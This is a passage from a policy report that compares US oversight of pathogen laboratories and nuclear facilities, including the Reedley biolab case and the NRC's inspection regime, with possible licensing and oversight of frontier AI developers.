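If the FBI was wrong, the sender is still unknown, but the case is not much more reassuring. Only a limited number of laboratories held the strain, so the sender probably worked in one or got the spores from someone who did.

Better screening would help, but it works best when very few people have access, because the number of false alarms grows with the number of people tested. Suppose one of the program's 8,902 cleared people means to misuse a pathogen, and a psychological test catches 90% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would probably flag that person, along with about 445 innocent people. An employer could not dismiss them all and would be tempted to ignore the warnings. Among 100 people, the same test would flag about five, and an employer could look into each of them properly.

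### Which controls would carry over to AI

Personnel clearance would carry over most easily to the employees who can copy a model's weights. A license could use the select-agent definition of access, which would cover system administrators and staff at a rented data center as well as researchers. The clearance requirement might also lead developers to give fewer people access, so that fewer would need clearance. But it would not stop a hacker in another country, who never applies for clearance. An AI agent that can reach the weights has no criminal record for the FBI to check, so the regulator would have to rely on limits on what the agent can do.

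Access logs could be more useful for AI than for pathogens. A door log shows that a scientist entered a room, but not what the scientist did there. A computer can record who read which file and how much data left the building. The records of Ivins's evenings in the laboratory became important only after the anthrax letters had been mailed. A log can prevent a theft only if someone reviews it at the time. A developer would also need to keep a copy where its own administrators cannot alter it.

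A two-person rule is easier to enforce on a computer than at a laboratory bench. Software can block the copying of a model's weights until a second employee approves, whereas a second scientist in the room may not be watching. Anthropic said in 2025 that its security measures included two-person authorization for model weights and limits on outgoing data. The rule doesn't protect the weights if two employees conspire or an attacker takes over both their accounts.

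Transfer approval would work for a developer that sends its weights to a cloud company or a research partner, because the law could require the recipient to hold a license too. But some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Regulators would have no list of recipients to approve, so the rule would in effect forbid publication. Legislators would have to decide openly whether they wanted that result, at least for the most dangerous models.

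Some parts of the program would not carry over well. A certificate valid for one building makes little sense for a model running in several data centers at once. Walls and guards still matter around the servers, but they do not stop theft over a network. A laboratory that leaves the program must document that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity. A developer could document that it had erased the copies it knew of, but it could not rule out others.

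The select-agent rules also do little about misuse by people outside the laboratory, since the public has no access to agents such as the plague bacterium. An AI company, however, may offer its model to millions of customers without giving any of them the weights. Even if the company cleared every employee and secured every server, a customer who got past the model's safeguards could still buy dangerous help.

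## High-containment laboratories that no register covers

The university in the plague example would not need a certificate if it studied only microbes that are not on the federal list, however dangerous they were. The Federal Select Agent Program would not inspect its lab and might not know the lab existed.

### How a laboratory stays outside the system

Suppose a private company uses investors' money to open a biosafety level 3 laboratory to study drug-resistant tuberculosis. The tuberculosis bacterium is not a select agent, so the company does not have to register. The safety conditions that federal agencies attach to their research grants do not apply either, because the company has no grant. It would need a CDC permit to import the bacterium, but generally not to buy it from an American supplier.

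Workplace safety inspectors could still enter the laboratory, as they can any other business, and some states and cities have their own rules. But no federal agency would be responsible for checking that the laboratory could contain what it was growing. The same gap exists for privately funded experiments that make an unlisted pathogen more dangerous.

### Counting the laboratories

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that none of the 12 federal agencies it surveyed was responsible for tracking the total number of high-containment laboratories, although several needed to know it. The number of level 4 laboratories had grown from 5 before the 2001 attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. GAO knew much less about growth outside the select-agent program.

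GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) found that no agency was in charge of the expansion or of the overall risk. GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser choose one body to assess how many laboratories the country needed and what combined risk they posed. GAO also wanted national standards for building and running the laboratories. The adviser's staff replied that a single body would not be a good use of national security resources, but would not explain how they had decided this.

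GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that there were still no standards and no national assessment. The number of laboratories registered for select agents had risen from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010. GAO used this count because there was no reliable total for high-containment laboratories, and warned that it was incomplete. The figures are for individual laboratories, so they are not comparable with the 230 registered entities of 2024.

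The White House science office disputed both that the number of laboratories had grown and that the risk had. GAO answered with probability theory. Suppose that each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year (an invented figure). The chance of at least one accident is then:

- with 1,362 laboratories, 1 − 0.9999^1362 ≈ 12.7%
- with 1,495 laboratories, 1 − 0.9999^1495 ≈ 13.9%

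The argument is sound if the new laboratories add to the old ones, but if they replace older, less safe ones, the total risk could fall. Nobody could settle the matter without knowing how many laboratories there were and how often they had accidents.

A power failure at the CDC's new level 4 laboratory in Atlanta shows why GAO wanted standards. Construction workers on a neighboring site had cut a grounding cable, and the laboratory's managers had not noticed. No pathogen escaped. Local building codes did not require anyone to monitor the cable, and no code dealt specifically with high-containment laboratories. GAO distinguishes the guidance in the main federal manual on laboratory biosafety from standards that a laboratory must meet.

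In 2013 the science office accepted GAO's recommendations to assess research needs periodically and to look into standards. A year later GAO told Congress that it still could not find a government-wide assessment or national standards.

### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found people in lab coats, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials. Some vials were labeled with the names of diseases, some had a code, and many had no label. The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which relies on sworn court filings and interviews with local officials.

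Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada, ran the operation under the name David He. His company sold Covid-19 tests and had no license for a laboratory at the site. The wiring could not reliably power the lab's 32 refrigerators and freezers, some of which had failed.

Several agencies became involved, each with authority over only part of the problem:

| Agency | What it could act on | What it did |
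|---|---|---|
| City of Reedley | Building violations and public nuisances | Got a warrant, then destroyed the contents under court orders |
| California Department of Public Health | Laboratory licenses and medical waste | Inspected the site and found unlabeled containers |
| FBI | Weapons of mass destruction and other federal crimes | Closed its inquiry after about two months, but stayed in touch |
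| CDC | Select agents and imported pathogens | Read the labels and tested nothing |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical tests | Led the investigation that ended in Zhu's arrest |

The CDC's role is the most disputed. Local officials say it would not talk to them until their congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. CDC staff visited in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They reported no evidence of select agents. Fresno County offered to pay for packing samples and sending them to a testing laboratory, but a CDC official replied that most of the material the agency could identify fell outside the select-agent rules. The CDC's authority depended on what was in the vials, which only a test could establish. The committee argues that the CDC could have tested anything it suspected of being a select agent.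 The CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek.

After the CDC left, workers clearing the building reported a freezer labeled "Ebola" with sealed bags inside. This is weak evidence that the virus was there. The Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) confirms that nobody ever tested the vials from the warehouse. The committee itself thought the other pathogens named on the labels did not fit a weapons program.

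Zhu could get most of his material without smuggling it. The CDC noted that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens, and the committee found no sign that any seller had checked his identity. Federal law does not require buyers of the tuberculosis bacterium to show identification, although it does require this of people buying some cold medicines, because criminals can turn them into methamphetamine.

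In May 2026 a federal jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) reports that the counts concerned $3.8 million worth of faulty Covid-19 tests and lies to the FDA about his identity. Prosecutors have not charged him with running an illicit laboratory, and his lawyer denies that he ran one. Zhu has asked for a new trial. His sentencing is set for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). On 9 November, nearly four years after Harper saw the hose, state health officials went to remove the last materials from the warehouse, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

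Early in 2026, acting on a tip from someone who had worked at a house in Las Vegas, investigators searched it and found more refrigerators containing vials. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* traces the house to a company registered under the name David He. Before Reedley, a customer's lawsuit had led to a court-ordered inspection of Zhu's warehouse in Fresno, where inspectors found pathogens stored in juice and soda containers. The Reedley site was discovered because of a hose. One man's businesses cannot show how common such places are, and the government has no register it could check to find out.

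### What the government has done since

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, mostly concerns federally funded work, but one section required the White House science office to develop a strategy within 180 days for dangerous research done without federal money. If the government lacked the legal powers to carry out the strategy, the office was to propose legislation by the same deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered such research.

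The deadline passed on 1 November 2025, and neither the strategy nor a legislative proposal appears to be public. The main policy to follow the order came out in July 2026 and still regulates research through federal funding. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bans federal money for experiments that could make a pathogen significantly more dangerous to society. It applies to any biological agent, so a scientist can no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted one. Institutions that take federal money must also monitor some of their privately funded research.

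This closes part of the gap at universities, but it does nothing about the tuberculosis company, because the main penalty is the loss of federal funds for up to five years. Even for universities, the details are unsettled. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their own guidance.

The CDC has proposed a narrower change, which would require anyone who holds an unregistered select agent without an exemption to report it immediately on a new form. Since 2003, people have discovered select agents at least 100 times in places not registered to hold them, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Typically a scientist had left samples behind, or a label had an obsolete name for the microbe. The CDC published the proposal on 8 September, and comments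 closed on 9 November.

The new form would give the program a better idea of how often this happens. But it relies on the finder to recognize a select agent, and nobody in Reedley could read the code on the vials. Reporting a forgotten vial may also mean admitting a violation, so a laboratory manager might quietly destroy it instead. The CDC could reduce that temptation by promising leniency to those who report promptly.

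Some members of Congress want to go further. Costa and Representative Kevin Kiley, also from California, have sponsored the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, which would make sellers of highly infectious agents keep records of their buyers. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board to review high-risk research, but only if it is federally funded. Any bill that has not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

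### Canada licenses by risk group

Canada has largely avoided this gap by basing its license requirement on how dangerous a microbe is. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, whose licensing rules took full effect in December 2015, sorts microbes into four risk groups. Anyone who grows, keeps or transfers a human pathogen from groups 2, 3 or 4 generally needs a license from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The requirement therefore covers salmonella, in group 2, and the tuberculosis bacterium, in group 3. Staff who work with pathogens on a shorter list, which includes anthrax, also need security clearance. Britain also requires central approval for new high-containment laboratories, according to The Scientist.

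Canada has issued roughly 1,000 licenses, and one license can cover several laboratories. The United States has about eight times as many people, so a similar system there might require about 8,000 licenses. That is about 35 times the number of entities in the select-agent program. Most of the extra licensees would work with microbes that seldom kill anyone, but each would still have to apply, name a safety officer, report accidents and admit inspectors. The regulator would have to handle the applications, reports and inspections without neglecting the few laboratories that could start an epidemic.

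The Canadian law doesn't generally cover uncultured patient samples. It also depends on people applying for licenses, and Zhu, who was living under a false name, probably wouldn't have. But once Harper was inside the warehouse, officials could have used the law to act against any cultures of HIV or tuberculosis simply because Zhu had no license for them. Canadian license holders must also check that a recipient has a license before sending a pathogen, which would have made his supplies harder to buy.

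### Developers that an AI license would miss

A license for frontier developers would leave similar gaps. A company could stay below the compute threshold and still produce a dangerous model. A foreign developer would not need an American license to train on computers in its own country, although Congress could require one before the developer sold access to Americans. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards with a little further training. A company can also spread a large training run over computers rented from several firms.

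A register of large computing clusters would be the nearest equivalent to counting laboratories. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI outlined one, requiring companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

At 40% of its maximum speed, a fairly typical rate for training, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, in 29 days:

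10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster half as large would not have been on the register, but it could finish the same run in 58 days. A lower limit would cover it, but would also cover many more data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Large clusters are much harder to hide than a room full of freezers. A cluster at the 2023 limit would need around 100,000 chips of the kind then in use and well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Few companies make such chips, so officials could look for undeclared clusters by comparing the register with sales records and grid connections. Having suppliers report to the register too might catch someone like Zhu, whom a register that depends on the holder's honesty would miss.

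Officials would learn little from even a complete register about what the computers were doing. The same cluster can be used to train a new model one month and to run a model for customers the next, much as a level 3 laboratory can switch from one pathogen to another. Officials would still have to ask the owner who was using the cluster and for what.

Cloud providers, which rent out computers, could supply some of those answers by checking their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal would not have required such checks on American customers. Identity checks also need to establish who controls a company, because a customer refused under one name can return under another. Zhu renamed his business when he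 moved to Reedley.

Splitting a run among providers is harder to deal with. If a developer divided 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers, each would see only 3 × 10^25, well below the American threshold. The slower connections between sites would make training less efficient, but a developer may accept that to avoid a license. A regulator could add the pieces together if every provider reported jobs above, say, 10^25 FLOP and identified the customer in the same way, but it would then receive confidential information about many harmless projects. It would also need separate reports from developers that own their data centers, since they have no cloud provider to check them.

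Neither tool would do much about downloaded models. Someone who alters one may need only a few chips for a few days. A cloud provider would see that as ordinary business, and the person may not need a provider at all. Regulators could act before a licensed developer published the weights, but not after, and they could not act against a developer beyond their reach. For biological weapons they have another point of control, because a would-be attacker may still need to buy DNA. The 2025 order called for DNA suppliers to screen purchases, including those by laboratories without federal funding. Using a downloaded model to write malicious software requires no similar purchase that a supplier could screen.

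## Government facilities that oversee themselves

Some dangerous sites have no license because the government owns them. The Departments of Energy and Defense run most of their reactors and weapons plants without NRC approval. Government pathogen laboratories must register, but the agencies that keep the register own some of those laboratories.

### Who oversees the exempt reactors

Government ownership alone does not exempt a reactor. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, holds an NRC license for its research reactor in Maryland. After fuel overheated there in 2021, NIST could not restart the reactor until the NRC agreed, which took about two years. The main exemptions are for reactors and weapons sites under two departments:

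| Facility | Who approves and oversees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department weapons sites | Energy Department | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise |
| Energy Department research reactors | Energy Department | No standing board, unless the facility does defense work |
| Naval reactors | A joint program of the Navy and the Energy Department | The NRC has reviewed designs as an adviser |
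| Army reactors | The Army | No outside license |

The usual arguments for these exemptions are secrecy and military need. Without them, a civilian regulator could keep a submarine in port. The Navy's record is the best evidence that self-regulation can work. The Navy has run reactors at sea since 1955 and reports that it has never had a reactor accident, though secrecy limits how much of this record outsiders can check. The program's director serves for eight years and is responsible for every reactor from design to disposal, but does not command the ships, so captains have no authority over the safety rules.

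The Army's record is worse. In January 1961 three men died at a small Army reactor in Idaho when one of them raised a control rod too far. The design allowed a single rod to set off a runaway reaction. The Army is now returning to nuclear power. In August 2026 it awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion to build and run very small reactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

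### The Atomic Energy Commission's two roles

These exemptions date from a time when the Atomic Energy Commission made weapons, developed reactors, promoted nuclear power and licensed private plants. In 1955, as part of its promotional work, the commission invited companies to build demonstration reactors, and a group led by the utility Detroit Edison proposed Fermi 1. The advisory committee reported its doubts to the commission in June 1956, and the commission at first kept the report from the public. Before the commission had ruled on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission granted the permit that August.

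The commission argued that the company would still have to prove the plant safe before operating it, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1961. But a regulator that wants a technology to succeed will find it hard to refuse a finished plant. Congress had tried to address this in 1957 by making the advisory committee permanent in law and requiring the commission to publish the committee's reports on license applications. The commission could still ignore the committee's advice.

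The Atomic Energy Commission also kept control of safety research. At hearings on emergency cooling in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories questioned the calculations behind its rules. The division that paid for their research was also developing a new type of reactor, and had given that project priority over safety work on existing plants.

The 1974 split separated the two roles only for commercial plants. The weapons sites and government research reactors went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, which still runs them and sets their safety rules. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, a department weapons plant near Denver, and the contractor running it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes.

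### A safety board that cannot give orders

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of growing concern about safety at the weapons sites, according to an Energy Department presentation, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026). The board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the department's roughly 100 defense nuclear facilities (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025).

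The board can investigate, subpoena witnesses and review the design of a new facility. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who is the "operator and regulator" of the sites under the U.S. Code. The secretary can reject a recommendation but has to respond publicly. The board is not allowed to delay construction, and it does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves.

In 2019, for example, the board recommended better protection for workers near the Savannah River Site's tritium plants in South Carolina, where a fire after an earthquake could expose them to large doses of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation. The board then asked for yearly reports on improvements, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

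The board should have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it has lacked since January 2025. A departure in October 2025 left Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). She was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment*, a chair without a quorum can issue recommendations for up to a year if another member agrees. That year has passed and there is no other member, so the board can't issue formal recommendations, which the secretary must respond to. Lee's staff can still inspect sites and offer advice.

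The board is also losing access to information. In its July letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months. The requests covered safety meetings, schedules for hazardous experiments in Nevada and the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules. Separately, the department paused support for the board's review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current from a faulty tester could endanger the people working on a weapon. The pause was to last while the department considered whether the board had jurisdiction.

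Some department officials argue that they need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum, and a March memorandum claimed that the secretary may decide what falls within the board's jurisdiction. The board replied in an April letter that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, and lets the secretary deny access only to people who lack a security clearance or do not need the information for their duties. According to Sosson, the department typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year, but that total does not show whether the board received the particular documents in dispute. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Nevada site was still withholding full access in November.

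### The NRC since 2025

Congress gave the NRC more protection than the safety board. The NRC can refuse a license, and the 1974 act lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner. Since 2025 the president has controlled the NRC more closely. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. The NRC's *Commission Correspondence* (2026) shows that the agency sent its regulatory priorities for the year to the White House regulatory office in January 2026.

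In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken out for the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to *DOGE goes nuclear*, a ProPublica investigation in Grist. The White House told ProPublica that commissioners "can be fired just like any other appointee". At a meeting that summer, Seth Cohen, a lawyer new to the government, told Energy Department officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records ProPublica obtained. He later became the department's chief counsel for nuclear policy.

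Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, concludes that it is no longer independent. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) told the energy secretary in a letter that they feared his staff had broken the firewall between the department and reactor regulation. Supporters of the changes answer that the NRC had become too slow, and a president can argue that voters should be able to hold someone accountable for the NRC's policies. The commission has five members again, and the last to join, former NRC staffer Douglas Weaver, won some Democratic votes. Cohen's remark is strong evidence of what one official expected, but it does not show that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor under pressure.

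As part of its 2025 drive for faster licensing, the administration also let companies build pilot reactors with the Energy Department's authorization instead of an NRC license. The department chose ten companies that August. The 1974 act keeps the NRC in charge of new demonstration reactors that the department operates to show a design is suitable for commercial use, so the administration classes the pilots as research.

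A final rule that the NRC announced on 22 October 2026 nevertheless lets commercial applicants reuse analyses and test data from Energy and Defense Department demonstrations. They must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, such as a different site. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes guidance, which took effect on 23 November, on how to use an earlier authorization in an application.

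Opponents of the rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commenters objected that some of the data might be classified, and that DOE and DOD accept different levels of risk and have different containment rules. The NRC replied that applicants must meet the same requirements as before and that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review". It added a passage to the rule to make this clear.

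The review's independence will depend on how closely NRC staff examine the borrowed data. In May the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told senators that the agency would not repeat the department's fuel tests but would check the results against its own requirements. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that he did not directly answer questions about how staff would judge whether the data were valid. The draft guidance also referred to adjusting the "focus and depth" of the review where another department had already examined a design, according to The National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026).

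It is reasonable for the NRC not to repeat a test, because it has always relied on data that applicants supply. But NRC staff know that an applicant wants its license, and they may be less suspicious of another government department, even though the Energy Department also wants its pilot reactors to succeed.

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, attribute much of the pressure on nuclear regulators to the AI industry's demand for electricity. They argue that the administration is using a supposed AI arms race to justify making regulators less independent, and that political control will lead officials to accept more radiation risk. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the nuclear firms expected to supply them. Their account of the pressure is convincing, but their forecast of greater radiation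 exposure is harder to assess because few of the new reactors have operated.

### Laboratories that inspect each other

The select-agent program has a milder conflict of interest. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both own laboratories that the program regulates, so since 2012 Agriculture inspectors have led inspections at the CDC's laboratories, while the CDC leads them at Agriculture's. In 2017 GAO found that such measures reduced the conflict, but that the program was still not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The program had generally made these changes after outsiders complained, and it had not formally assessed the risks of its structure. Britain assigns this oversight to its general workplace safety regulator, which is separate from the public health agency.

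The exchange of inspectors did not prevent an accident at the CDC in June 2014. Staff in a high-containment laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria with a chemical, using a method that nobody had properly tested on anthrax. They checked a sample for growth after 24 hours, saw none, and sent material to less secure CDC laboratories. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate from the original test. The CDC offered antibiotics to the dozens of employees who might have breathed in spores, and none of them fell ill.

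A larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had supplied as dead. Dugway had been irradiating spores and sending them out for defense research for more than a decade. Investigators tested the 33 batches Dugway still had and found live spores in 17. Suspect samples had reached all 50 states and several other countries, again with no known illness.

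Dugway tested samples after irradiation, but a small sample can easily miss a few survivors. Suppose that a laboratory tests 5% of a batch in which 10 spores are still alive. Each survivor has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance of missing all ten is:

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground was a registered laboratory, open to inspectors from outside the Army. But dead anthrax spores are not a select agent, so once Dugway had classed a batch as dead, it could ship the batch without approval. Dugway was therefore deciding for itself whether the rules applied. In 2017 the select agent program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods of killing agents and to certify the results.

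### What separation an AI license would need

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An American licensing law would probably have a similar exemption, but Congress should define it by how a model is used rather than who buys it. A developer may sell the same model to the army and to the public, and thieves could steal its weights whoever the customer is. The ordinary license could therefore cover training and storage, and exempt only military or intelligence use.

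That use would still need an outside examiner. The unsigned framework of November 2026 calls for independent testing of AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, and a board with security clearances could do it. To avoid the nuclear safety board's troubles, Congress would have to let the new board order a pause, give it a quick way to enforce its right to information in court, and keep members in office until their successors arrived. If Congress would not let an outside body stop a military system, the next best option is to follow the Navy's arrangement and appoint a long-serving safety director who does not command the operations that use the AI.

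Agencies that buy AI have a different conflict of interest. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the department also examined their models for a license, it might overlook faults in a model it needed, or use a slow review to get better contract terms. The Energy Department, which would do the testing under S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act, also uses frontier models in its laboratories. Its scientists could still run the tests, since few people elsewhere can judge whether a model reveals weapons secrets. But an agency that does not buy the models should decide whether a model passes. That agency would need staff with security clearances who could see the raw results and repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests is usually much easier with a model than with reactor fuel.

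The closest parallel to the Atomic Energy Commission is the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development in an emergency, but the department also promotes exports of American AI as part of a national strategy to lead the field. A secretary might hesitate to stop a company whose success is a government goal. Britain has the same problem because its AI Security Institute belongs to the department that promotes the AI industry, though the conflict matters less while the institute cannot refuse permission for a model.

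A separate commission would free licensing from the duty to promote AI, but as Hanson's dismissal shows, it might not be independent of a president who wanted faster approvals. Congress could also adopt the 1957 remedy and require the commission to publish its technical staff's findings before it decides, removing only security-sensitive details. Commissioners could still overrule their staff, but they would have to do so publicly.

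The regulator should also decide who qualifies for an exemption. If a developer could exempt a model by declaring it a national security project or certifying that it had removed the model's dangerous abilities, the public would be relying on the same kind of judgment that Dugway made about its spores.

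## Resident inspectors and continuous oversight

Once a commercial reactor is operating, the NRC keeps at least two of its own employees at the plant to watch how the company runs it. The agency uses these resident inspectors' findings in the Reactor Oversight Process (ROP), its system since 2000 for grading problems at each plant and deciding how to respond. People who want close regulation of frontier AI often have such inspectors in mind, though bank supervision may be a better model.

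### A resident inspector's work

The NRC began the program as a trial in 1974 and launched it in full in 1978, according to the agency's *Resident Inspector Program*. By December 2022 it had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. On an ordinary day an inspector might read the control room log, watch operators test a pump, walk through part of the plant, and check whether the company has fixed the faults it has listed. Employees can bring safety concerns to the inspector. Resident inspectors also work some nights and weekends, and they give the NRC its first assessment of any incident.

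NRC regulations give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, provided the inspectors follow the security and radiation rules. The company must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors cannot shut down a reactor on their own authority. They report their findings to the operators and to their managers at the NRC, and the agency decides whether to issue an order.

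Most resident inspectors live near the plant, so they could easily become friends with the people they inspect. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Ethics rules also bar them from owning shares in many nuclear companies. They spend some time inspecting other sites, which the NRC expects will make them more objective.

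### Following one fault through the system

The ROP divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency equipment ready, maintaining the barriers around the fuel, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover the radiation doses of workers and the public, and one covers protection against intruders and sabotage.

The NRC gets its information on each cornerstone from company reports and inspections. Companies report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. Every plant also receives baseline inspections, however good its record. Resident inspectors do some of these, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices do the rest.

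When inspectors find a problem that is more than minor, the NRC grades it by color. For faults in reactor equipment, the color usually depends on how much the fault raised the core damage frequency:

| Color | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 10^-6 |
| White | Low | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Red | High | Above 10^-4 |

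Suppose inspectors discover that poor maintenance had left an emergency cooling pump unable to start for three months. (The numbers are invented.) The plant's probabilistic risk assessment gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10^-5 a year with the pump working and 1.4 × 10^-4 without it. The pump was out of action for a quarter of the year, so the increase is:

(1.4 × 10^-4 − 2 × 10^-5) × 0.25 = 3 × 10^-5

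This is a yellow finding. If the company had noticed the fault after three weeks, the increase would have been about 7 × 10^-6 and the finding would have been white, so companies have a reason to look for their own faults.

The NRC sends the company a preliminary grade, which the company can dispute with its own calculations. The final grade, a color, then goes into the action matrix, a table that matches a plant's overall performance to the NRC's response. Its five main columns run from "Licensee Response", where a plant gets only the baseline inspections, to "Unacceptable Performance".

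Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (May 2026), a single yellow input makes a cornerstone "degraded" and puts the plant in the third column, "Degraded Performance". The company must identify the root causes of the failure, and an NRC team checks the analysis and repairs in a supplemental inspection. Managers from the company and the NRC also meet to discuss the corrections. The plant can normally keep running, but the finding stays open until the plant passes the inspection.

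NRC officials can respond more harshly or leniently than the matrix calls for, but only with approval from the agency's most senior staff official, who must tell the commissioners.

### From subjective grades to colors

Before 2000, NRC managers graded each plant from 1 to 3 in areas such as operations and maintenance, usually every one to two years. In 1994 several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to study the agency. As Longstreth and colleagues recount, the firm found that the official rules kept plants safe but inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution by the NRC for refusing its requests. The study should be read with some caution because the utilities had an interest in lighter inspection. But a year later the NRC's own inspector general found that inspectors had no clear idea how to focus on the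 most significant safety issues.

GAO made the opposite complaint in 1997, criticizing the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Without a fixed scale, it was hard to tell whether the agency was too harsh or too lenient, and it may well have been both.

The dispute peaked at a Senate hearing in July 1998. Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, described nearly 20 years of failed reforms and asked for objective criteria. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk and performance. NRC chair Shirley Jackson said the agency was already developing such an approach. The NRC suspended the old grading system, tested the new one at eight reactors, and introduced it everywhere in April 2000.

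The industry welcomed the change, and its trade association was still praising the system's "openness, predictability and objectivity" 25 years later. A former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, also praised the system. That praise is better evidence that the system was more than a concession to the utilities.

The color system still required some judgment. Inspectors had to decide whether a problem was more than minor, and NRC regions differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. A grading system also cannot address a fault that inspectors miss, such as the corrosion that had eaten deep into the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio before workers discovered it in 2002.

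### Fewer hours of inspection

In July 2025 the NRC told its inspectors to do the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of the usual average. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper from February, proposed much deeper cuts, and the commissioners approved them with some changes on 25 March. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, baseline inspection hours will fall by 38%, including the reductions made in 2025 and those then proposed for security. The staff paper put the existing program at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site, so about 1,250 would remain.

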